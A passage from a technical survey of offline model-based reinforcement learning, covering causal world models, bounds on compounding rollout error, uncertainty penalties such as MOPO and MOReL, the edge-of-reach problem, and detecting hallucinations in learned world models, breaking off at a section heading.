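The toy car has to reach a destination. Its state consists of its direction, speed, two velocity components and two coordinates, and the action is the steering angle. When a policy keeps the speed constant, the sideways velocity nearly determines the forward velocity, so a model can wrongly use one in place of the other.

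FOCUS classified 99.3% of the possible links correctly. LNCM, an earlier method designed for data from interventions, got 52%, because it gave nearly every link a probability of about one half. Replacing the flexible test with a linear one lowered the accuracy of FOCUS to 62%. Breaking the rule about colliders, by conditioning on every other variable including the next-step ones, lowered it to 65%.

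The next table shows the returns of the trained policies, with the spread between runs. "Random" data come from random policies, "medium" data from one partly trained policy, and "replay" data from that policy's whole training history. The replay data are the most varied.

| Task and data | FOCUS | MOPO (no mask) | LNCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, random | 68.1 ± 20.9 | −30.3 ± 49.9 | 9.9 ± 42.5 |
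| Car, medium | −58.9 ± 41.3 | −50.1 ± 34.2 | −5.4 ± 32.5 |
| Car, replay | 86.2 ± 18.2 | 46.2 ± 28.1 | 11.4 ± 24.0 |
| Pendulum, random | 23.5 ± 17.9 | 8.5 ± 6.2 | 13.3 ± 0.9 |
| Pendulum, medium | 24.9 ± 14.1 | 2.5 ± 0.1 | 3.1 ± 0.7 |
| Pendulum, replay | 49.2 ± 19.0 | 43.4 ± 7.7 | 16.3 ± 6.4 |

The mask helped a lot on the random car data. On the medium car data, which follow a single route to the destination, every method failed, and FOCUS had the lowest average. The medium pendulum data are also narrow, but FOCUS did best on them. Its lead on the pendulum's replay data is well within the spread between runs. When Zhu and colleagues added increasing amounts of replay data to the medium data, FOCUS needed a smaller share of replay data than MOPO to perform well.

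The FOCUS experiments use the inverted pendulum because most other tasks in the MuJoCo simulator have no causal links for FOCUS to remove. MuJoCo runs many small physics steps between one recorded state and the next. If the hip affects the knee in one small step and the knee affects the foot in another, the recorded hip position affects the next recorded foot position. After enough small steps, nearly every variable affects every other, so the mask is all ones and FOCUS becomes equivalent to MOPO. The journal version, *Offline model-based reinforcement learning with causal structured world models* (2025), also reports that FOCUS outperforms competing methods on two benchmarks.

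*Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) examines the true dynamics of MuJoCo Playground, a newer set of simulated robot tasks, and disputes the common assumption that each variable depends on only a few others. It recommends methods that let the set of relevant variables change with the state. For example, floor friction affects a walking robot's foot only while the foot touches the floor, but a fixed mask has to keep friction as an input at all times.

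### Learning the variables as well as the links

FOCUS needs variables that are already meaningful, such as speed and position. BECAUSE, a method that Lin, Ding and colleagues presented in a 2024 paper of the same name, learns its own variables. It models the transition as

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top M\, \mu(s'),$$

where the networks $\phi$ and $\mu$ turn the current state and action, and the next state, into lists of factors. The matrix $M$ records which current factors influence which next ones. Training alternates between improving the two networks and re-estimating $M$ with conditional independence tests that, as in FOCUS, hold the other current factors fixed. A further network learns to give high scores to unfamiliar states and actions, and the planner subtracts this score from the predicted reward.

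Lin and colleagues want to remove two kinds of misleading association. One comes from the environment, such as blocks of one color usually lying in one place, and the other from the habits of the behavior policy. For the second, they average the matrices estimated from different batches of data:

$$\bar M = \frac{\mathbb{E}_u\big[M(u)\,\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_u\big[\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\big]},$$

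where $u$ stands for the hidden factors. They present this as a way to recover the unconfounded transition, but it has the same form as the *observational* formula in FuzzyBear, so any bias from the demonstrator's choices remains. The interventional average would be $\mathbb{E}_u[M(u)]$, with no policy in it.

The experiments cover three environments, each with random, medium and expert data, and each tested both as in training and in a changed form:

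- In Lift, a robot arm lifts a block, and the change breaks the link between the block's color and position.
- In Unlock, an agent in a small grid world collects keys and opens doors, and the change alters the number of doors.
- In Crash, the goal is to produce a collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian whom another car hides from view, and the change alters the number of pedestrians.

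The table gives average success rates. MOPO had the highest averages among the ten rival methods.

| Method | Same environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| BECAUSE | 73.3% | 43.0% |
| BECAUSE without pessimism | 64.4% | 32.4% |
| BECAUSE with all links kept | 57.9% | 33.2% |
| BECAUSE with links estimated only once | 39.3% | 25.2% |
| MOPO | 53.4% | 28.1% |

Compared with keeping every link, learning the links adds 15 points in the same environment and 10 in the changed one, so the gain isn't specific to changed environments. A poorly estimated set of links does worse than none (fourth row). The results also vary by task. With expert data in the changed Unlock environment, BECAUSE succeeded 82% of the time and MOPO 40%. In the changed Crash environment with medium or expert data, BECAUSE reached about 20%, and several other methods did equally well.

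Lin and colleagues repeated the Unlock tasks with images as input. With medium data, BECAUSE solved 62% of the original tasks and 72% of the changed ones, compared with 30% and 15% for the better of two rival methods. With random data, BECAUSE solved 6% of the changed tasks and that rival solved 5%. The comparison didn't include MOPO.

### Adding a causal layer to image models

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, tested a causal layer on a wider range of image-based models, adding it to eight world models. The layer learns a causal graph among a model's internal variables. They then changed one thing in a simulated scene, such as an object's position, reran the simulator, and had the model pick the correct next image from a set of candidates. The four benchmarks were three bodies moving under gravity, a chemistry-like task, scenes of flat shapes,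 and scenes of cubes.

The layer raised the share of correct picks in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in 10 and left it unchanged in one. The largest gains were on the gravity task, where two models went from about 11% to 41%. But on the chemistry task, the layer worsened longer predictions, which a dream policy depends on. All eight models became less accurate ten steps ahead with no change to the scene, and one fell from 78% to 25%.

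The gains may also not come mainly from the causal graph. In an ablation on the gravity task, the unmodified model picked the right image 11.5% of the time and the full method 31%. A version that kept the new training schedule but bypassed the causal layer reached 27.7%. The full method also received the simulator's true state during training. Without that signal, its accuracy on unchanged scenes fell from 91% to 9%.

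Other work combines causal ideas with models that represent a scene as separate objects. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2025) report that their agent learns faster and performs better than other leading agents on tasks with many objects. The agent uses separate object representations in its world model and causality-aware networks for its policy and value estimates, so this comparison doesn't show how much the causal part contributes.

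### Better graphs or more varied data?

Ghosh and colleagues most directly tested whether a better causal graph improves predictions. Their tasks require several agents to cooperate, for example by opening two doors in the right order or by passing each other in a narrow corridor. They generated the training data with expert agents that took a random action with probability $\sigma$, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.99. They then compared an ordinary model with similarly sized models whose inputs were weighted by a discovered causal graph.

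Across 1,240 trained models and 295 datasets, Ghosh and colleagues found that models with more accurate graphs also predicted an adversarial policy's data better, with a correlation of 0.59 between graph error and prediction error. But graph error correlated even more strongly (0.69) with the prediction error of an ordinary model that never received a graph. When they held $\sigma$, the randomness of the actions, fixed, the correlation between graph error and prediction error was −0.01. More random actions improved both the graph and the predictions, and the graph itself made no detectable difference.

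However, in the corridor task with the most random data, the masked model had about a tenth of the ordinary model's error. The mask was also cruder than the one in FOCUS, because it gave each input a single weight for all the outputs. In the two-door task, it left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs open at every setting. Ghosh and colleagues included a FOCUS-style baseline, whose error grew far larger than the other models' error as the test policy moved away from the expert. That baseline trained only on nearly pure expert data, while the others also had data with many random actions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method itself.

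A test on tic-tac-toe used a finer mask, with a separate network predicting each square from only the inputs its mask allowed. When the data included random moves, masks found by causal discovery worked about as well as the true mask. Masks with the same number of links in random places were much worse, with errors up to 10,000 to 100,000 times as large after a million games. The masked model also predicted illegal moves, such as one player moving twice in a row, as well as it predicted legal ones. The unmasked model predicted illegal moves poorly, and it did worse as the training data became more random. Random legal moves vary which square a player picks but never whose turn it is, so the unmasked model could still use the board to tell who was moving.

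Whether the mask helped in the two-door room depended on what changed. When the researchers swapped which door was open and which was closed, both models predicted the doors badly. But the masked model's error in the agents' positions was about a ninetieth of the ordinary model's, because the mask kept the unfamiliar door signals out of that prediction. When they stretched the room, the mask roughly halved the error if the agents could see only part of it, but made predictions worse if they could see everything. The mask made no difference when the rule of movement changed so that an agent walking into a wall reappeared on the opposite side, because a graph records which variables matter, and the change affected only how they mattered.

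Someone with a fixed log can't add random actions to it, but may know part of the causal graph without running any tests. For example, an engineer who knows that wipers don't affect a car's speed can leave the wiper out of the inputs that predict it.

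## How fast do imagined rollouts go wrong, and how are they kept near the data?

Even a model with the right inputs makes some error at every step, and an imagined rollout feeds each prediction into the next. The damage depends on how long the rollout runs and whether the policy it follows reaches situations that the model predicts poorly.

### From one-step error to error in value

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and that the model predicts them exactly. Suppose also that its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $e$ in *total variation*, for every state and action. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so $e = 0.01$ means that no event's probability is off by more than one percentage point. Let $V$ be a policy's true value and $\hat V$ its value in the model. Subtracting one from the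 other gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{T}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[V(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big].$$

The bracket compares the average of one function, $V$, under two distributions. Since $V$ lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, misplacing a share $e$ of the probability changes its average by at most $eR/(1-\gamma)$. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state, then $\Delta \le \gamma eR/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and therefore

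$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma R e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $e = 0.01$, the limit is 99. No policy's value can exceed 100, so a one-step error of 1% guarantees almost nothing about the estimate.

This result, the *simulation lemma*, is looser than it has to be, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed. The derivation lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and the imagined distributions of states still overlap, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps. Their bound is

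$$\Delta \le \frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-e)},$$

or about 50 in the example. A simple case reaches this limit exactly. An agent earns 1 at every step forever, but in the model it has a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. Its true value is 100 and its value in the model is 50.

The overlap formula also gives a less severe estimate of the same error. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, 5% of rollouts have gone wrong after 5 steps, 39% after 50 and practically all of them after 1,000. This calculation counts the rollouts that contain an error, but doesn't measure how much the error changes their value. The bounds on value assume the largest possible effect, where every error replaces the best future with the worst and the rollout never recovers. Real errors often have smaller effects. For example, the controller that holds the ball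 near 62.5 closes a fifteenth of the remaining gap at each step, so in a model with the right rule, half of any error in the ball's height disappears within ten steps.

All of these calculations assume that $e$ holds in every state the rollout reaches. But error on held-out data is an average over the states in the log, and the error can be ten times higher along a route that few logged drivers took. Total variation is also a poor measure for some models. If a deterministic model puts a robot's foot one millimeter from its true position, the total variation is at its maximum of 1, because the predicted state never occurs. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) give an alternative in *MOPO* that measures the distance between the predicted and true next states, but it requires the value to change smoothly from state to state, which they consider generally impossible to verify.

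### Why optimizing in the model makes errors worse

The bounds so far apply to a fixed policy. Choosing the best policy inside the model doubles the possible loss, as Lobel and Parr note, because the model's value estimate may be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the one ranked first.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which the model lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. Suppose this is the model's only mistake among a thousand possible transitions. An agent that moves at random will seldom encounter it, so the average prediction error will be low. A policy trained to reach the goal quickly will go through the wall every time, so one in three of its steps will be wrong instead of one in a thousand. This is called *model exploitation*. Chance errors partly cancel out over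 many rollouts, but optimization selects the errors that raise the predicted return.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable in environments with finitely many states and actions, as long as the policies can vary continuously. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy has the same value, in the model or in reality. In the proof, if some small change to a policy raises its true value but lowers its value in the model, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. If no policy has such a change, both values always rise together, and the two rankings agree. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this exploitability.

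The reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also asks when a model can reverse two policies by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$ both in the model and in reality. With rewards between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/e}}{2}.$$

For $e = 0.01$ and a margin of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives a horizon of 100 steps, the formula rules out only reversals of more than about 50 points.

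### Short rollouts from real states

In practice the damage can be much smaller. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained a policy for the one-legged robot Hopper with a learned model and found that its returns in the model and in the real simulator were highly correlated. Across their environments, the models tended to predict returns that were too low. Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), keeps the rollouts short:

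1. Train an *ensemble*, several networks that each learn from a different random sample of the data, to predict the next state and reward.
2. Pick a recorded state at random.
3. Run the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from that state, with a randomly chosen member of the ensemble predicting each step.
4. Add the imagined transitions to a pool, and train the policy on the pool.
5. After many such rollouts, collect new data in the real environment and return to step 1.

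The tasks last 1,000 steps, while $k$ is between 1 and 15 on Hopper. The policy can still take distant rewards into account because a value network $Q$ estimates what comes after each imagined transition. Training adjusts this network toward

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

which is the reward plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state. Researchers call this use of one estimate to train another *bootstrapping*.

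Janner and colleagues derive a limit on how far the return estimated from such rollouts can exceed the real one. It simplifies to

$$2R\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error in the states that the new policy reaches. One more step lowers the limit exactly when $\varepsilon_m < \gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi$. A model is therefore worth using only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy. Without any assumption about how well the model generalizes, they had to put its error under the new policy at $\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi$. This is always larger than $\varepsilon_\pi$, so the best choice would be never to use the model. They then measured the error for policies at increasing distances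 from the data. It grew more slowly when the model had more data, which can justify a few steps.

On Hopper, increasing the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15 during training worked best, but one-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained worse policies, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed length with one that adapts to where the model seems reliable. Rollouts can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that if training counts only the reward at the starting state, the policy ignores the future.

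### Lowering the reward where the model is uncertain

With a fixed log, step 5 is impossible, so nothing corrects the model's mistakes. MOPO runs a single round of MBPO with a lower reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma},$$

where $u(s,a)$ is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action. Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's return under $\tilde r$ inside the model never exceeds its real return. The gap between model and reality is a sum over the steps of the *imagined* rollouts, where each step contributes the difference that a wrong prediction makes to the expected future value. The penalty at each step is at least as large as that contribution.

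With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, $\lambda$ is 99. An error of 1% reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, which cancels almost any reward the agent could earn. Suppose one policy stays near the data, where $u = 0.001$, and earns 0.6 per step. Another goes further from the data, where $u = 0.005$, and the model predicts 0.9 per step. The penalties are 0.099 and 0.495, which leaves 0.501 and 0.405, so training selects the first policy. The second may still be better in reality, because 0.405 is only a lower bound on its reward per step.

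In practice $u$ is unknown, so MOPO substitutes the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, and the user has to tune $\lambda$. The proof doesn't cover this version. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the data include an expert's episodes. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty for real robots.

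*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the model, any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and which gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted reward from entering HALT is $-100$. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version treats a pair as unknown if any two ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

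The sooner a good policy would reach an unknown pair in reality, the more this construction can underrate it. With rewards between −1 and 1, the underestimate from this source is at most $200 \times 0.99^t$ for a policy that reaches one after $t$ steps. This bound is 73 points at 100 steps and 1.3 points at 500. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty is better because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to the region near the data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a construction equivalent to MOReL's, except that the final state is worth 0 instead of a large negative amount.

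COMBO (2021) keeps the policy near the data without an uncertainty estimate. While training the value network, it lowers the values of state-action pairs from imagined rollouts and raises those of recorded pairs, so an imagined action has to look much better than a recorded one before the policy will switch to it.

These defenses address thin data but do little about confounding. If the log contains thousands of hugs but not the type of bear, every member of an ensemble will learn that a hug gives 0.85 on average. Because their predictions agree, MOReL would classify hugging as known, although its true average is 0.25. An ensemble may do better with the ball and the overly regular controller. If some members learn the true rule and others the reversed one, their predictions for an untried force will differ by several units, and a penalty on that disagreement will keep the policy away from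 it. The penalty won't help if the members all have the same architecture and all learn the reversed rule.

### Imagining backward from the data

A forward rollout starts from a recorded state but can end in states the data doesn't cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead generates rollouts backward, so that they lead to recorded states. Its method, ROMI, trains a model to predict the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. A second network proposes actions that could plausibly have led to a given state. From a recorded state, ROMI steps backward several times and adds the resulting path to the dataset. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains a policy on the enlarged dataset.

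The advantage is clearest in mazes where the log contains no collisions, so the model has no information about the walls. A forward rollout may cross a wall and end in an unfamiliar place that the value network overrates, while a reverse rollout always ends at a recorded state. The table compares ROMI with a version that uses forward rollouts and with BCQ, the model-free algorithm it builds on. A score of 0 means random behavior and 100 means expert behavior, and each score is an average over three training runs.

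| Task | Reverse rollouts | Forward rollouts | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a small maze | 139.5 | 8.1 | 41.1 |
| Point in a medium maze | 82.4 | 93.6 | 9.7 |
| Point in a large maze | 83.1 | −2.5 | 38.3 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 68.7 | 79.5 | 75.3 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 35.3 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 20.2 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

MOPO also failed in the small maze, where its uncertainty penalty did not keep the policy away from the walls. Forward rollouts did as well as reverse ones in the medium point maze, which has fewer obstacles on the way to the goal. On open ground, forward rollouts can do better. With data from a partly trained HalfCheetah policy, MOPO scored 70 and ROMI 49.

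An imagined path that ends at a recorded state can still contain impossible steps. A reverse model trained on data that include no contact with a wall could generate a path through it, and if both ends of the path were in states the data cover, the policy would learn the false shortcut. ROMI reduces this risk by proposing only actions similar to the recorded ones. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs data in which some episodes reach the goal or earn high rewards.

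### The edge of reach

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether model error is the only problem by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true rules and keeping everything else the same, including the short rollouts. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty drops to zero and the methods that use one become the same algorithm. The table shows scores averaged over three datasets per robot. MOBILE was the strongest method with an uncertainty penalty at the time, and RAVL is the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

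| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Short rollouts combined with bootstrapping cause this. For example, suppose the recorded states in a corridor are cells 1 to 10, the agent moves at most one cell per step, and rollouts last five steps. Cell 15 can then appear only as the last state of a rollout. The network uses its estimate for cell 15 to train the value of cell 14, but no rollout continues from cell 15, so nothing corrects that estimate. If the estimate is 50 when the true value is 0, cell 14 gets 49.5, and the error spreads back until cell 10 has a value of 47.5. The policy then learns to move toward cell 15, so more rollouts end there. Because the network generalizes between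 neighboring cells, raising the value of cell 14 can also raise the estimate for cell 15, and the values can grow without limit.

Sims and colleagues reproduced this in a simple two-dimensional world, where the trained policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary state at the edge. Correcting the values of only the edge states, 0.4% of those sampled, solved the problem. On the robots, the model would have had to predict rewards of around 100 million per step to produce the exploding value estimates. Its predicted rewards stayed below 10, so falsely high rewards in the model can't explain the estimates.

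Their statement that existing methods "completely fail" fits Walker2d and two of the three Hopper datasets, but performance on HalfCheetah fell little. The experiment is also artificial, because someone with a perfect model would have no reason to stop rollouts after a few steps. The practical risk is that a developer improves the model but keeps the old rollout length. The penalty, which had kept the policy away from the edge, then shrinks along with the uncertainty. Sims and colleagues also found evidence for this in methods related to MOBILE. Existing penalties tend to be largest where value estimates are least reliable.

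RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates as the target:

$$Q_n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s', \pi(s')).$$

The networks disagree most about states that training never updates, so the minimum of their estimates is low there. With this change, the learned and the perfect model give similar scores, which also suggests that the learned models were already accurate on these tasks. RAVL does not correct confident errors in the model, and Sims and colleagues recommend combining it with an uncertainty penalty where model error is significant.

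### Scores on the standard benchmark

Sims and colleagues also compared methods on twelve datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. The datasets come from random policies, a partly trained policy ("medium"), that policy's whole training history ("mixed"), and a blend of medium and expert data. The table shows scores averaged over the three robots, all obtained with learned models.

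| Method | Random | Medium | Mixed | Medium-expert | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the data | 2.4 | 56.1 | 24.8 | 62.7 | 36.5 |
| EDAC (no world model) | 23.4 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 110.6 | 76.0 |
| MOPO | 25.9 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 95.1 | 70.3 |
| COMBO | 21.2 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 101.5 | 66.8 |
| MOBILE | 29.7 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 112.0 | 80.0 |
| RAVL | 27.6 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 109.2 | 77.3 |

Like RAVL, EDAC takes the lowest of several value estimates, but it trains only on the recorded data. It comes within four points of the best method that uses a world model, so the world model adds little on these tasks. The world model helps most on random and mixed data, which cover more situations but contain less good behavior to copy. These datasets record the robot's full state, so the scores don't show how the methods handle a confounded log.

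### Judging the whole path

Because recorded data alone are often enough for these tasks, Kim and Sreenath kept only 100 of the 1,000 episodes in each dataset for *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). They argue that a rollout can be unrealistic even when every step in it is plausible. In the warehouse, for example, a hard push moves a box either 40 cm or 10 cm, depending on its weight, but no recorded box moves 40 cm on one hard push and 10 cm on the next.

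Their method, IDI, therefore judges the last eight transitions together. A network trained to give similar codes to nearby windows from the same episode turns each eight-transition window into 64 numbers. IDI measures the average distance from an imagined window to the ten nearest recorded ones. If that distance is greater than for 95% of recorded windows, IDI discards the newest transition and ends the rollout. The table shows scores averaged over five training runs. All rows use the same policy-training algorithm, which keeps the policy near the recorded actions.

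| Training data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 episodes, no model | 93.2 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| 100 episodes, no model | 67.4 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| 100 episodes plus 1-step rollouts | 74.5 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| 100 episodes plus 5-step rollouts | 84.6 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
| 100 episodes plus 10-step rollouts | 78.9 | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| 100 episodes, stopping at ensemble disagreement | 86.4 | 81.7 | 77.8 |
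| 100 episodes, IDI | 88.1 | 85.4 | 81.9 |

With a tenth of the data, IDI recovers about four fifths of the lost performance. Most of that gain comes from using a model with rollouts of a sensible length. IDI scores 1.7 to 4.1 points higher than stopping rollouts based on ensemble disagreement, but the standard deviation between runs is 2 to 3 points. Stronger evidence for judging whole windows comes from HalfCheetah, where IDI's score correlated at 0.94 with the actual rollout error, compared with 0.31 for ensemble disagreement. Accepted rollouts lasted four to six steps on average.

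IDI still bootstraps from the last accepted state, which could in principle bring back the edge-of-reach problem. The risk is smaller because accepted states lie near recorded ones, whose values do get updated. The filter also rejects any new behavior that doesn't resemble the log, even if it would work better.

### Repairing the model with preferences

All of these methods leave the model's errors in place and limit how much the policy can use them. RENEW, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues published in July 2026, tries to correct the errors without new recordings. People easily notice when an object passes through a wall, so RENEW asks for comparisons between imagined transitions. The question is which one is more realistic, because an annotator who judged success at the task might prefer the agent that took the shortcut through the wall. The model's parameters $\theta$ are then trained so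 that

$$P(\sigma^0 \text{ preferred to } \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\ell_\theta(\sigma^1) - \ell_\theta(\sigma^0)\big)},$$

where $\ell_\theta(\sigma)$ is the log-probability that the model gives to the segment $\sigma$. Fitting the labels makes realistic transitions more probable in the model. RENEW draws its questions mainly from states where an ensemble disagrees, updates the model, and measures the disagreement again.

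In mazes of four sizes, models trained on 500 transitions predicted 84% to 88% of transitions correctly. After 1,600 labels on randomly chosen states, accuracy rose to between 90% and 93%, and RENEW reached 94% to 97%. However, labels carry little information. A model trained from scratch on labels needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

The labels came from a program that knew the true outcome, so the experiments don't show how well human judgments would work. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and uncertainty instead of the returns of policies trained in the repaired models, but a maze model that is 97% accurate may still contain the one false opening that an optimized policy would use. Human judgment would also miss some errors that matter for causal questions. For example, a video of a car that brakes late on a snowy road and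 stops in time looks realistic, and only someone who knew there was ice under the snow would reject it.

### Predicting several steps at once

Errors also accumulate more slowly if the model makes fewer predictions. A model that predicts eight steps at a time needs 125 predictions to cover 1,000 steps. If each prediction has a 1% chance of being wrong, 72% of rollouts contain an error, compared with practically all rollouts when the model predicts one step at a time. The advantage disappears if predicting eight steps together is eight times as error-prone. Diffusion models suit this approach because they can generate a stretch of states together, without feeding each predicted state back into the model to get the next.

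The difficulty is that the agent acts throughout the stretch, and the model needs some description of those actions.

| What the model receives | What it can evaluate |
|---|---|
| The current state and one action | Any policy, one step at a time |
| The current state only, predicting a stretch | The behavior policy |
| The current state and a fixed sequence of actions | Plans that don't react until the stretch ends |
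| The current state and a code for a skill | Any choice among skills present in the log |

Fixed action sequences suit a planner that observes the real state and then replans, but not a policy that chooses each action after observing the result of the previous one. The skill model OPOSM avoids this problem by letting a low-level policy react within each skill. In the larger mazes, planning with OPOSM worked far better than planning with a single-step model.

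Predicting more steps at once also requires more data. A one-step model can combine pieces of different episodes, but a model of eight-step action sequences needs examples of whole sequences. If the demonstrator took the dream policy's action 80% of the time at each step, only about 17% of the recorded eight-step stretches would follow the dream policy throughout.

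## How can one tell that a rollout has left reality?

Short rollouts and uncertainty penalties limit the damage from bad predictions, but using a rollout as evidence also requires knowing which predictions are bad. This is seldom clear from the images, since a video model can render a false future as sharply as a true one. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, call such errors *hallucinations* and try to detect them from the model's internal computations.

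### Three failures and three signals

Their dataset, MMBench2, holds 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, walking robots, mazes and Atari games, with every action and reward recorded. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten. A *tokenizer* compresses each frame into a code and can turn the code back into a picture. A dynamics model then takes the past and the action and refines random noise, in a few steps, into the code for the next frame.

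Each stage can fail in its own way.

- **Misread scene.** The tokenizer gets the picture wrong before any prediction starts. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- **Ignored action.** The model predicts a plausible next frame that hardly depends on the action.
- **Diverging scene.** Over many steps, impossible events appear. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a player scores.

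Hansen and Wang test for the second failure by *action shuffling*. They randomly swap the recorded actions among the sequences in a batch and measure how much the model's error in predicting the recorded next step rises. If it rises by less than 10%, they count the model as ignoring the actions.

They also compute three signals that need no correct answer for comparison. The first decodes the predicted code $\hat z$ into a picture, encodes the picture again, and measures the change:

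$$u_r = \big\|\hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z))\big\|.$$

If the tokenizer can't draw a scene properly, the scene's code will change in the round trip. The second signal, $u_f$, measures how much the estimate of the next code still changes during the later refinement steps. If the past and the action determine what comes next, the estimate should settle early. The third, $u_s$, is the variance among predictions that use the same past and action but start from different random noise (*seeds*).

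All three signals rise when a lot is moving on the screen, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each one by $m$, the typical change in the code from one step to the next. Except during live data collection, $m$ is an average for the whole task, so dividing by it changes how tasks compare with each other but not the order of rollouts within a task.

On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, defined as the gain in image accuracy over repeating the last frame. The sequences came from 200 tasks, so part of the correlation may reflect which tasks are hard. That part wouldn't help someone with a single environment, who needs to know which moments are hard.

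The next table shows how well each quantity detects two of the failures. The score (AUROC) is the chance that a case with the failure ranks above a case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Quantity | Ignored action | Diverging scene |
|---|---|---|
| Decode and re-encode residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability of the refinement steps | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Disagreement across seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
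| Instability, not divided by motion | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Motion alone identifies diverging scenes nearly as well as the signals do. This is probably because a scene counts as diverging if the model does no better than repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves. Dividing by motion also raises the signals in tasks with little motion. The signals add more for ignored actions, where motion alone reaches 0.803.

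### Is it all a matter of coverage?

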